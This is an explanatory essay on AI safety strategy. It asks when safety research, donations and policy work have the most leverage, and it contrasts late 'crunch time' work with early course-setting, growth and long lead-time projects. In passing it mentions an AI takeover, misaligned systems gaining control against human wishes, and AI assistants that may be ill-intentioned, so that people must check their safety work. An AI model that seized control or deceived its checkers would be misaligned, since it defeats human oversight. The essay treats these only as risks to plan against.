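# Crunch time: when AI safety work has the most leverage

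## What the crunch-time claim says

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm, whether because people misuse it or because the systems pursue goals nobody meant to give them. Researchers, policy specialists and donors in the field have to decide when to spend their time and money, as well as what to spend it on. Many of them believe that most of their influence over the outcome will fall in a short period, which they call crunch time, just before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If they are right, a young researcher might do best to spend the years before it preparing, and a donor might do best to save a large sum for it. But both could miss their best chances by waiting if the belief is wrong.

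### The terms

Crunch time ends when transformative AI arrives. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on an AI's effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. It has never been easy to apply. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that it is far from obvious what would count as a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

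For planning, a rougher marker is enough. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at the point where civilisation changes. By then, AI might have doubled the rate of technological progress, left half of all people permanently unemployable, or become able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals departed from human ones). Ord picks this point because people generally want their plans to produce results before it, since the changes are likely to disrupt plans that mature later.

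A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to different arrival dates for transformative AI. The spread of these probabilities matters more than the single year people often quote. Ord's median is 2038, for example, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Once AI systems do this research, each improvement may speed up the next. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024, discussed takeoff speed in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, published in February 2026. She described a fast takeoff as one that takes about 12 months. During takeoff, there may be a window when AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet beyond human control. AI labour, the research and other work that people can buy from AI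 systems as computing time, would be most useful then.

Leverage is how much a given amount of work, money or influence would change the outcome if used at a particular time in a particular scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates leverage from probability. For example, the leverage of an hour's work in a scenario where companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 is what that hour would achieve if the scenario came true. The scenario's probability is a separate factor, so a scenario with high leverage may still deserve little attention because it is improbable.

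### Where the phrase comes from

In AI safety, "crunch time" first referred to a much longer period. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, applied it to the whole present age, comparing humanity to a student who must study as much as possible in the last hour before a final exam. In 2021 a variant appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates in public. "Final crunch time" meant the last few months to few years before transformative AI, while "crunch time" still meant this century. The variant came with a list of preparations, from learning neuroscience to finding out how much rest one needs. Readers kept the shorter timespan but dropped the word "final". The person who coined the variant came to regret it because readers were losing sight of Yudkowsky's point that the hard studying already had to happen, and considered "endgame" as a replacement.

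Rose Hadshar gave the phrase a more careful definition in January 2023, in *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*. She starts from the set of all decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out, spread over time. A commenter on her post suggested some examples: whether a company releases a particular model on a particular day, what reward a developer trains a system on, whether a laboratory reveals a new capability, and what a legislature writes into law. The decisions differ in how much they matter and how easy they are to influence. How easy depends on who is trying, since people differ in whom they know and how many steps they are from, say, the US president. Nobody can now influence past decisions, even those that may have mattered enormously.

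Hadshar defines crunch time as a particularly concentrated period of important decisions that people can still influence. She leaves open whether such a period will occur, and doubts that there would have to be only one or that anyone would recognise it. If one does occur, people can use the concept to judge when to stop improving their position and act directly, and many of them can use it as a common cue. The opportunity to influence decisions may also end abruptly, as it would after an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. A particular actor can reach a point of no return, after which nothing it does changes the outcome, well before any visible catastrophe.

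Cotra uses the term more narrowly than Hadshar, tying crunch time to the moment when AI begins to accelerate AI research rapidly. Her usage includes a prediction that automating AI research will cause the decisions to cluster. Hadshar's definition doesn't specify a cause, so a treaty negotiation or a war could bring on crunch time in her sense while humans were still doing most AI research.

### Three claims in one

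People who invoke crunch time may be asserting any of three things:

- (a) The most important decisions come late.
- (b) An hour or a dollar does more late than early.
- (c) People should therefore hold resources back now and use them then.

Claim (a) is about the decisions, and (b) is about how much someone can influence them. Either can be true without the other. The most important decision of the century may be made by five people in a room that no safety researcher can enter, in which case (a) is true and (b) is false. If the big decisions were instead spread evenly over twenty years, (a) would be false, but (b) could still be true because an hour of safety work might achieve more late, when researchers have better tools.

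The philosopher William MacAskill gave a precise version of (b) for history as a whole in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He counts one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to an altruist living then, provided she spends it on direct work instead of investing it. (The altruist is a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the far future.) Without that condition, you might favour the earlier altruist only because she could invest the gift and spend it later. *Slowing AI*, a short post on when delaying AI is worth most, notes that people often assert (b) about the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models. It roughly agrees, but adds that the difference depends on the goal and that its size is unclear even for a particular goal.

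Claim (c) follows from the other two only if the resource survives the wait and the late work can be done without earlier work to build on. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) discusses the second condition in terms of serial depth, the number of steps in a piece of work that people must do one after another, however many workers they have. His example is a skyscraper, which builders have to put up storey by storey. If a safety method needs five rounds of experiment, each designed around the results of the last, a tenfold increase in staff during the final year will not fit all five rounds into that year. Ord concluded that saving research labour for the last possible year would obviously be a mistake, though he was less certain about serial depth than about the other factors he considered and could not say how many years ahead the research had to start.

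Lead time, the calendar time between starting work and its taking effect, causes a similar problem. Cotra's example is a stockpile of protective equipment and vaccines, which takes years to build. AI systems may become good at the dangerous things the stockpile is meant to guard against before they can help much with building it. Cotra thinks AI help will be most valuable right before runaway progress begins, and she favours preparing to spend heavily on it then. But she also told 80,000 Hours that people "shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all".

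### What can be carried forward

Money holds its value better than the other resources. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's work on the question gives the example of one dollar that grows at 5% a year and becomes $17,000 after 200 years. People planning for crunch time have far less time. Over eight years the same rate adds a little under half, which would not by itself justify much waiting. The argument for a reserve, money that a donor holds for crunch time, therefore has to rest mostly on (b). It also assumes that there will be something to buy. Cotra warned that the leading companies might keep their best systems to themselves or charge outsiders very high prices for them.

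A researcher can't store working time, so being idle in 2027 won't give her two years to use in 2030. But she can use 2027 to produce something that lasts. She can earn and save money, or learn a skill, though Ord counts learning a skill as carrying labour forward only if the improvement endures and needs little upkeep. She can also recruit. Ord thought that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, with the movement growing exponentially until it has reached the people most open to it and then levelling off. Growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which overlaps heavily with AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times its present size, which is much faster growth than savings in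 a bank would see. All of these options take effort and most have to begin early, so people who want to save themselves for crunch time have to work hard now on something other than the final problem.

Knowledge is easy to store, but it goes out of date. Ord calls the underlying difficulty nearsightedness: the further off a risk is, the harder it is to see what work will be useful against it. A researcher may pick the wrong risk, or the wrong approach to the right one, or do work that others would have done anyway or that later tools would have made easy. Ord judged in 2014 that specific research done then could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. As his 2026 essay illustrates, large language models did not exist nine years earlier, so a safety technique designed closely around the systems of that time would have had to carry over to a different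 technology to be useful. Some knowledge does compound, however. Later researchers can use early findings to decide where to look, and work that shows a whole line of effort to be misdirected is worth more the sooner it comes.

Influence can grow or shrink while people wait to use it. An official who rises through a ministry for ten years gains a great deal of it. Ord classed political influence, like money and committed supporters, as a general-purpose resource. These resources suffer least from nearsightedness because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. Forethought observes that many safety people now work at or alongside the leading AI companies, but expects that closeness to count for less if transformative AI takes decades, because the field will be more crowded and a government may be running the project.

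### A worked example

Hadshar's two properties of a decision give a simple way to write leverage down:

leverage = importance of the decisions still open × chance that a unit of effort changes them

In this invented example, a donor has $1 million and crunch time is eight years away. One decision, perhaps the wording of a safety standard, is open this year, and the right choice would leave the world 20 points better off than the wrong one. The decisions made in crunch time are worth 100 points. Spending the million now has a 2% chance of tipping the standard, which is worth 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 points. Spending a million in crunch time has a 1% chance of tipping the later decisions, which is worth 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. So (a) and (b) both hold. The donor's money would also grow to about $1.48 million if invested at 5%, and if the chance rises in proportion, waiting yields about 1.5 points. On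 these figures, (c) also looks right.

Now suppose a handful of officials make the late decisions, and the donor's money can hardly influence them, so the chance per million is 0.1%. A late million is then worth 0.1 points. The crunch-time decisions are as important as before, but (b) is false.

Suppose instead that the chance is 1% only if there are trained people to hire, and 0.2% otherwise. If nobody has trained them, the donor's $1.48 million produces about 0.3 points, and she would have done better to spend it on the standard. But if she pays for the training now and other donors bring $10 million in crunch time, the training raises the chance for each of their millions from 0.2% to 1%, and her gain is 10 × 0.008 × 100 = 8 points. With trained staff available, a dollar spent directly on the decisions still does more late than early, as (b) requires, but the best use of her own million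 was to spend it early on training. This result depends on somebody having saved or raised the other $10 million in time. If every donor paid for training and none kept a reserve, there would be no money to hire the trained people in crunch time.

Much of the disagreement about crunch time is over which numbers should replace these. Some people think late work matters most, because decisions cluster near the end and AI labour multiplies whatever people do then. Others think early work matters most, because it compounds and the last steps depend on it. A third group advises against planning around any single period. They disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, which determines how long money, people and knowledge have to grow, and about how fast progress will be once AI does the research, which determines whether crunch time lasts long enough to use. They also disagree about whether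 a small community will still have influence by then, and how fast donors should spend in the meantime.

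## The case that late work counts most

The oldest reason for leaving safety work until late is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far in advance which work will help. Ord described it in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. His example is a woman who believes that AI is the greatest threat to humanity's survival and spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that policy work would have done more, or that mainstream AI researchers were going to solve her problem anyway. Ord faults her for leaving so much to luck when she could have waited until she knew more, rather than for failing to foresee this.

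Moderate losses are enough to produce Ord's tenfold discount on early research. Suppose, for illustration, that each of his four hazards (working on the wrong risk, taking the wrong approach, duplicating effort and lacking later tools) halves the expected value of an early hour of work but reduces that of a late hour by only 10%. The early hour then keeps about 6% of its full value (0.5⁴) and the late hour about 66% (0.9⁴), so the late hour is worth roughly ten times as much. If the danger is closer and each hazard reduces the early hour's value by only 20%, the early hour keeps 41% of its value and the late hour is worth 1.6 times as much.

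Ord estimated that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years ahead. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers who took part. His own median for transformative AI is now only 12 years away, and safety researchers now have large language models to study. So a 90% discount looks too steep for most research done today, though it may still suit problems that nobody has yet encountered in practice.

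### Working on the real systems

Late researchers will also have more relevant AI systems to study. The person who coined "final crunch time" in 2021 started from the view that most alignment research, the work of making an AI's goals match what people intend, will happen in the last few years before transformative AI. By then developers will have solved most of the problems of building it, and safety researchers will be able to test their ideas on systems much like the ones they need to align.

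Most alignment research in 2021 was abstract, partly because there were no powerful systems to experiment on. Near the end, researchers will have models to study that are clever enough to misbehave in ways their designers hadn't imagined. Some people also preferred theory because they thought that fixing observed failures would only block the kinds of misbehaviour people had already noticed, and that alignment required a deep understanding of intelligence. But theory often follows practical skill, so even they might gain from better systems to experiment on. The 2021 post describes a sandbox where researchers could quickly try out many designs and training methods. A second AI would watch the experiments and look for general principles of alignment, and a theorem prover would turn those principles into precise criteria for judging a design.

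A more extreme version of this view, which has circulated on LessWrong, holds that 90% of the real safety work will happen between the day a developer finishes training the first model capable of causing a catastrophe and the day it starts using that model internally. On this view, today's experiments are only weak stand-ins because the models that matter don't exist yet.

The person who set out this view still wanted the experiments done. Safety researchers' time will be extremely scarce during crunch time, when each day of delay might cost the company a billion dollars in revenue, so months of work now would be worthwhile if they saved days then. Early experiments can show which technique to try first and which people are good at what, and they produce software that researchers can reuse. One critic replied that a misleading experiment could be worse than none, because people would enter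 crunch time confident in wrong ideas and might miss a fatal problem. The experiments' defender agreed, and thought that junior researchers in particular read too much into the numbers.

### More help from AI

Cotra's case rests on AI labour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, she said that once AI has fully or almost fully automated research at a leading company, progress that people had expected to take ten to thirty years might take one or two. By default, nearly all the AI labour would go into improving AI further. Cotra wants society to redirect as much of it as possible to protection. Each generation of AI would help people align and control the next, patch software before attackers find the flaws, and detect new pathogens.

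She admits that this can sound like a crazy plan, since it relies on the source of the problem to solve it. But she argues that societies have often done the same with other technologies. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, for example, but the police got cars too. With AI, she worries about how little time there may be to respond.

Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why anyone should tie this effort to the start of automated AI research instead of using AI help as soon as it becomes available. One of her reasons is that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may be only about 12 months away at that point, so people should switch to work that produces results quickly and need to have started the slow projects already.

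Cotra's other reason is that AI systems have uneven skills. Her friends in machine-learning research get much more help from AI than she does with grant decisions, and she expects AI to be weaker the further a task is from coding and machine learning. But people could direct systems that are good at AI research to produce a model that is good at biodefence or moral philosophy. Producing such a model earlier might take too much effort to be worth attempting. All of this assumes that the window opens and that it lasts for months, not days.

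Cotra thinks AI help can be valuable before crunch time. If AI became very good at mathematics first, she would want funders to consider moving money towards mathematical safety research straight away. She presents crunch time as a prediction about when many tasks that have been hard to automate will become easier to automate, not as a reason to wait.

### Attention and decisions

Policy work may also achieve more late, because more people in power will be listening. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have often made very large efforts when they cared enough. Governments would also have a way to intervene, since frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. Vice President JD Vance has already read *AI 2027*, an essay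 by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

But attention can also make things worse. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum warned of a "valley of doom" at moderately high levels of government awareness, where officials understand how powerful AI could be and want their own country to have it first, but don't yet take the danger seriously enough to cooperate. If that is right, policy specialists will find officials easier to reach in crunch time, but those officials may be committed to a race. Greater attention is therefore a less secure reason for late work than better information, which can hardly hurt research.

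Some decisions can't be made well until late because the model they concern doesn't exist yet. Making a model safe usually requires its developer to spend more money, accept delays or give up some performance, which people in the field call the alignment tax. A company can promise in 2026 to make these sacrifices, but it can't make them until it has the dangerous model and must choose how long to test it and whether to deploy it. A safety researcher working there at that time could influence these choices directly, rather than only influencing the promise five years earlier.

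### Buying time early or late

If the time just before dangerous AI arrives is so valuable, people might try to get more of it. One suggestion is to stop AI development just short of that point and do the safety work then. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the opinions its author had heard in debates about slowing progress.

The most detailed analysis of the idea came in 2023, in a series of forum posts about slowing AI. The writer began by listing the benefits of extra time. Researchers can do more technical work, governments can respond, and the field can grow and gain influence. Companies can also do the extra work needed to align a model (the "alignment tax"), but only if that model already exists.

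He then listed what would be different near the end. Researchers would have more powerful models and a clearer idea of what the systems that could cause a catastrophe would look like. The people in charge would be more aware of the risk. But many more people would be trying to influence AI, and the world might be changing much faster. He didn't estimate how much more valuable late time would be, but a commenter in a related discussion guessed that a year with fairly advanced AI might be worth ten times as much to the safety field as a year with the AI available then.

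The writer thought that slowing AI early mostly doesn't compete with slowing it late, and that a policy for slowing AI now would make similar policies more likely later. The exception is a careful company's lead over its rivals. Suppose such a company is six months ahead of a reckless one. If it stops for six months now, it gains six months with models that aren't yet dangerous, but the rival catches up. When both are close to a critical system, the careful company can't delay without letting the rival go first. If it had kept its lead, it could have used those six months to make the critical system safe.

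In a contribution to a 2023 debate on pausing AI, he applied this reasoning to several scenarios:

| Scenario | His verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows equally | Great | Critical systems arrive later, and people have longer to work near them |
| One careful company slows now | Bad | It falls behind and can't slow the frontier later |
| Leading companies slow together now | Bad | They use up the lead they would need later |
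| Leading companies slow together in crunch time | Great | They gain time when it is worth most |
| The US imposes a moratorium now | Bad | Other companies catch up, some of them abroad |
| The US adopts strong regulation | Good | It prevents unsafe work in the US, though the frontier could move elsewhere |
| Countries agree a strong global treaty | Great | It prevents unsafe work everywhere, unless it collapses |

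A temporary halt can also shorten crunch time by allowing a rush afterwards. In April 2023 the writer estimated that a large language model's final training run cost about $40 million, which was tiny for technology companies worth around a trillion dollars, so they could spend far more on a single run. If they did so after a halt, dangerous AI would arrive later than it otherwise would have, but progress through the last and most important stage would be faster. Raising the price of computing for everyone would avoid some of these problems because it would slow leaders and followers about equally, whereas a temporary ban on the largest training runs would hold back only the leaders.

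His conclusions depend on the leaders being more careful than the companies behind them. In 2023 he thought the world was lucky to have such leaders, and he named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and possibly Anthropic. If the followers were just as careful, letting them catch up would do much less harm.

These plans also depend on how large the lead is. Some people had hoped that Anthropic would be six months to a year ahead as superintelligence approached, but this looked doubtful because it had less computing power than its rivals. *Have we already lost?* (2026) argues that such plans have become substantially more plausible, now that Anthropic's best models compete with OpenAI's. But being level with OpenAI is still well short of a six-month lead. Cotra bets that the top few companies will be within about a month of each other when crunch time starts. A company that is one month ahead can delay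 for roughly one month before its rivals catch up, so a much longer crunch time would require an agreement between companies or government action.

If there were clear warning that a 12-month takeoff was about to begin, Cotra would vote to stretch it to ten years or longer. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and restart, since a restart could produce a sudden jump.

Redirecting AI labour is compatible with a pause because a pause can be partial. By default almost all AI labour would go into further AI progress, and in a complete pause none would, but society could choose any share in between and use the rest for the protective work that the pause was for. Cotra also thinks it may be worth advancing AI slightly further before stopping, if that yields systems that are much better at biodefence and still controllable.

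In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence raises. The proposal would also spread power across more companies and countries. The 2023 analysis treats having more companies near the frontier as a disadvantage, because they are harder to coordinate and a careful leader has less room to slow down. The number of companies might matter less if a common limit already applied to all of them.

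### Preparing for the last stretch

People who believe late work counts most still have plenty to do beforehand. The 2021 post that introduced "final crunch time" is mainly a list of preparations. The most important may be securing access, because alignment researchers will need to be working with the most capable AI, in positions where developers can build their results into systems as they deploy them. Even a brilliant result will achieve little in crunch time if a researcher needs three months to find someone at the company to read it.

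Much of the rest of the list is about personal readiness. Researchers should learn now whatever they would otherwise have to study during crunch time, which might include computer security and geopolitics as well as machine learning. They should also get better at noticing early when a line of research is failing, and deal with poor sleep and procrastination before crunch time begins. The post suggests that people spend a week or a month each year trying to be as productive as possible, regardless of cost, to find out what works. It also raises the possibility of paying someone to always be nearby to talk problems through, which would be extravagant in an ordinary year but cheap in crunch time.

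New AI tools may be arriving every month by then, or faster. Researchers could practise picking up unfamiliar tools quickly, and a few people could work full-time on turning new developments in AI into methods that others can use. The author also worried that some people might deceive themselves about the situation and that others might become frantic or depressed. The post tentatively suggests meditation, and a commenter pointed to the training of military officers and medics, who have to think clearly under pressure.

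Other readers suggested ways for groups to prepare. One thought that teams of two to four people could greatly increase their output if they already trusted each other, knew they shared goals and had learned how to resolve misunderstandings. Such trust takes time to build, so the teams would have to form well before they were needed. Another proposed drills in which an organisation spends a day or a week acting as if, say, Google DeepMind had just announced a dramatic advance, with journalists asking for interviews and an emergency meeting that evening. A third suggested a network of people who would continue in other careers until someone gave the signal.

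One reader asked who would give it, fearing that people would waste much of crunch time arguing about whether it had begun unless they agreed on a procedure in advance. Wiblin similarly worried that AI companies might still be debating whether to move their resources to safety when the window closed. Cotra agreed that large corporations struggle to change direction suddenly. She wants them to raise the share of AI labour they devote to safety steadily as their systems improve, to avoid needing a large, sudden shift at the end.

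For the years before crunch time, Cotra advises doing the work that AI will be least able to do quickly. Apart from physical stockpiles, her main example is making the public familiar with an idea. She thinks it takes years before officials naturally consider an option like a US–China treaty to slow AI. If they have never heard of it, they may not think to ask an AI system to work out the details. She would also like governments to remove the red tape that keeps them from adopting AI, because otherwise regulators will have much slower tools than the companies.

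The prospect of automation also affects the order in which researchers should take on projects. Some advise postponing work that requires a lot of programming and experiments until AI agents can do most of it. In their example, a researcher who starts a big project now finishes it in seven months. If she instead writes a detailed plan for it, completes ten small projects in six months, and then does the big one in two more with AI help, she finishes eleven projects in eight months. They make an exception for a big project that other work depends on, because postponing it would delay that work too.

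The advice for crunch time is to stop building capacity and start using it. Someone who has been training new researchers should put them to work, and someone who has been building relationships with officials should ask them for a decision. The podcast Cognitive Revolution said in 2026 that crunch time was "arguably here now", noting that predictions Cotra had made in January were starting to come true within the first couple of months of the year. Anyone persuaded by this would have to abandon slower preparations immediately, so the value of the advice depends on how well people can tell when crunch time has started.

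### Whether safety gains on the danger

During the 2023 debate, one commenter insisted that crunch time had already arrived, especially since OpenAI released GPT-4. The analysis's author replied that he mostly used the term for a period shortly before critical systems when alignment research is much more productive, and that this period didn't seem to have begun. The commenter doubted it ever would, because he didn't expect research to become productive enough to reduce the risk in relative terms. He wanted no more advanced systems until researchers could explain how the existing ones worked internally.

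The writer's reply clarifies what he meant by crunch time, but it makes higher productivity part of the definition and gives no evidence that such a period will come. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers some support for the commenter's pessimism. It reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes.

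How much this matters depends on the decision someone faces. A government deciding whether to halt AI now or in three years should care a great deal if danger is growing faster than safety, because each new generation of models would leave it in a worse position. For a researcher who can't affect the pace of AI, the final problem will be just as hard whenever she works on it. If an hour near the end gets her ten times further than an hour now, the later hour is worth more to her even if the world has become less safe.

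Another commenter questioned how productive AI labour would be. The commenter argued that people need enough expertise to check an AI assistant's work before they can safely delegate the hardest parts of alignment to it, because the assistant may be incompetent or ill-intentioned. If so, AI labour might speed up the easy parts of safety research and leave the hard parts about as slow as before.

Even if late work achieves much more per hour, there may be few hours in which to do it. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* grants that researchers in the last stage will know more about how advanced AI works and will probably have test results from early versions. But they will also be under severe time pressure, since a less careful developer may deploy first if they wait. A team of 50 people does 3,000 person-months of work in five years and 150 in a three-month crunch. If each late person-month achieves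 ten times as much, the crunch achieves as much as 1,500 early ones, so the team still does two-thirds of its useful work before the crunch starts.

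## The case for doing the work early

Ord's 2014 essay is the source of the tenfold discount on early research, but he spent more of it on work that should come early. He described four considerations that can make an hour of work worth more the sooner someone does it: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

### Ord's four considerations

Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if not. It helps more the earlier it happens, because every year on the wrong course uses up a year of everyone's work. Suppose 100 people will work on a problem for ten years and their approach is wrong. Showing this at the end of the first year frees 900 person-years for a better approach, while showing it at the end of the ninth frees only 100. Ord's own example was that effective altruists might be training specialists in one risk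 when they would do better to develop people who could work on any of several.

Self-improvement is any lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do. A student gets more from a degree early in her career because she has longer to use it. An organisation also gains more from becoming efficient early, or from becoming less likely to collapse, which Ord thought particularly important. But it takes time for the gain to make up for the work missed while achieving it. If a year of training makes a researcher 20% more productive, she gets more done overall only if she has more than six years left, counting the year of training. With twelve years left, which is the time to Ord's current median for transformative AI, she does the equivalent of 13.2 years' work instead of 12. With four years left, she does 3.6 instead of 4.

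Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord gave two examples in his 2026 essay for Forethought. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked these cases because they succeeded, so they show how large the gains can be but not how often people achieve them. Both also took about a decade or more.

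Serial depth favours early work because some steps have to follow others. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI labour would not remove this constraint, because a deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each hard to reach without the one before. If 100 AI systems work on it in parallel, they can all move on once one of them finds the first insight, but they still have to go through three or four steps. AI might make the steps much shorter, though. If each took a month instead of a year, four steps would take four months. Serial depth is therefore a stronger reason to start early when a step includes a slow experiment or a human decision. The business examples Ord knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

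From these considerations, Ord drew up a rough schedule in which people would put more of their effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth for the decade after 2014, then turn to research on specific risks in later decades. Career advice might likewise move from building the movement or setting its course, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. He thought it quite plausible that an hour spent early on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. If he measured both this figure and his discount on early research against late research, an early hour spent on growth would be worth about a hundred early hours of research.

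He allowed exceptions. People might need early research to find out whether a risk was credible, to give the subject academic standing, or to keep a movement going, since few would stay with one that remained abstract for years. A reader of the Global Priorities Project version argued that interesting research is also better for recruiting people who want to do research than talk about doing it, which attracts people who like to talk.

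The first decade of this schedule ended in 2024. Anyone who follows it and shares Ord's current median of 2038 would already be moving into direct research. Yet in 2026 he told Forethought's readers that people working on transformative AI are probably undervaluing projects that need five years or more. His reason was that transformative AI may come much later than the median. This uncertainty also makes a phased schedule hard to follow, because nobody knows how long each phase will last.

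### When nobody knows the deadline

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt built on Ord's essay by treating AI's arrival date as unknown. If AI comes soon, only the people already working on safety will have been able to prepare for it. If it comes later, many others will have joined them, so one more person-year of work will add less. He concluded that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early.

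His argument depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose making AI safe seems equally likely to take 100, 1,000 or 10,000 person-years. Raising the total from 100 to 1,000 then improves the chance of success as much as raising it from 1,000 to 10,000, for a tenth of the additional work. Returns like these are logarithmic, so one more unit of work is worth about 1/x, where x is the total work done before the deadline.

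Cotton-Barratt compared an extra unit of work on two problems. S was the problem of making AI safe if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years, and L was the same problem if it arrived 20 to 70 years away. In his first model, work done today has no effect on how much work others do later, and the relative value of the two is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it (which accounts for nearsightedness), and r is the total work the problem will receive.

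In the second model, work leads to more work. Anything that raises the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whatever the total, so the length of time before the deadline drops out. One unit is a bigger percentage of a small total, however, so the work people have already done on each problem, h, now matters:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

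He collected estimates of the four ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked:

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of early and late arrival | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of today's work | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work before the deadline | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
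| h(L)/h(S) | Work done so far | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so the direct effect of extra work on early arrival is worth about three times that of extra work on late arrival. The second model, which counts only growth, gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

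The inputs were guesses by a handful of colleagues. The first model's answer would range from about 0.12, using the lowest estimate of every ratio, to about 150, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the results at face value and concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. He also thought people would tend to neglect early arrival because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% probability will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was sensible. Early arrival seems much more likely now than it did in 2015, which raises the first ratio. How much leverage each arrival date offers is a larger question, but the uncertainty alone is a reason to start early.

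Starting early is an advantage when the deadline is uncertain, because work planned for later won't count if the deadline comes first. One reader of Ord's essay doubted that starting early helped, arguing that someone who takes the easy gains first leaves harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects should cancel out. That is correct if everyone knows the deadline, since a unit of work then adds the same amount to the final total whichever year it is done.

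An illustrative example gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose transformative AI comes in 2028 with probability 0.2 and in 2036 with probability 0.8. People will have done 1,000 person-years of safety work by 2028 and 10,000 by 2036. Returns are logarithmic, so a unit is worth 1 divided by the total:

unit done now = 0.2 ÷ 1,000 + 0.8 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00028

unit done after 2028 = 0.8 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00008

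Late work is worth more only if a late unit does more than 3.5 times as much as an early one. The tenfold advantage that some people have suggested for late work would be enough if it applied to one researcher but not to the rest of the field. If better tools make everyone ten times as productive after 2028, the last 9,000 person-years count as 90,000, and each late unit adds to a much larger total. A late unit is then worth 10 × 0.8 ÷ 91,000, or about 0.00009, while an early unit is still worth about 0.00021. On these assumptions, no general rise in productivity, however large, would make late work worth more. To justify waiting, a researcher would have to gain more from it than the rest of the field does, perhaps by seeing which problems everyone else had neglected.

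The answer also depends on the other assumptions. If the probability of arrival in 2028 is 5% instead of 20%, a late unit of work has to achieve only about 1.5 times as much as an early one. If instead returns don't diminish, so that the thousandth person-year is worth as much as the first, the figure is 1.25. Cotton-Barratt warned that the results of his own models depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

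### Work with long lead times

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, early work helps only if it is finished by then. A five-year project won't be, so the reason to start one early is that it can't be done at the last minute. If transformative AI arrives in 2036, a five-year project must start by 2031 to be useful, and nobody in 2031 is likely to know that this is the deadline.

In his Forethought essay, Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once thought there was no time for another book, but now finds that argument weaker than it seemed. He thinks similar reasoning applies to founding a research field, finishing a PhD, training students and rising through a government department.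 If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He also weighs a consideration against such projects: safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work that people can finish soon.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people should do now the work that AI will be worst placed to do in crunch time. This advice also helps people choose among slow projects. It favours work that takes a long time however clever the workers are.

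Physical defences fit that description well. Wiblin imagined an AI system that designed an excellent device against new bioweapons and told people to make ten billion of them, but was no good at manufacturing. Cotra thought AI would generally be better at tasks where success shows quickly, because developers can train it on them more easily. A person can quickly read and approve an AI's plan, but it takes a year to find out whether an AI can direct thousands of humans and robots for a year. She thought robots might speed up production by crunch time, but someone who builds the stockpile and the factories beforehand doesn't have to rely on that.

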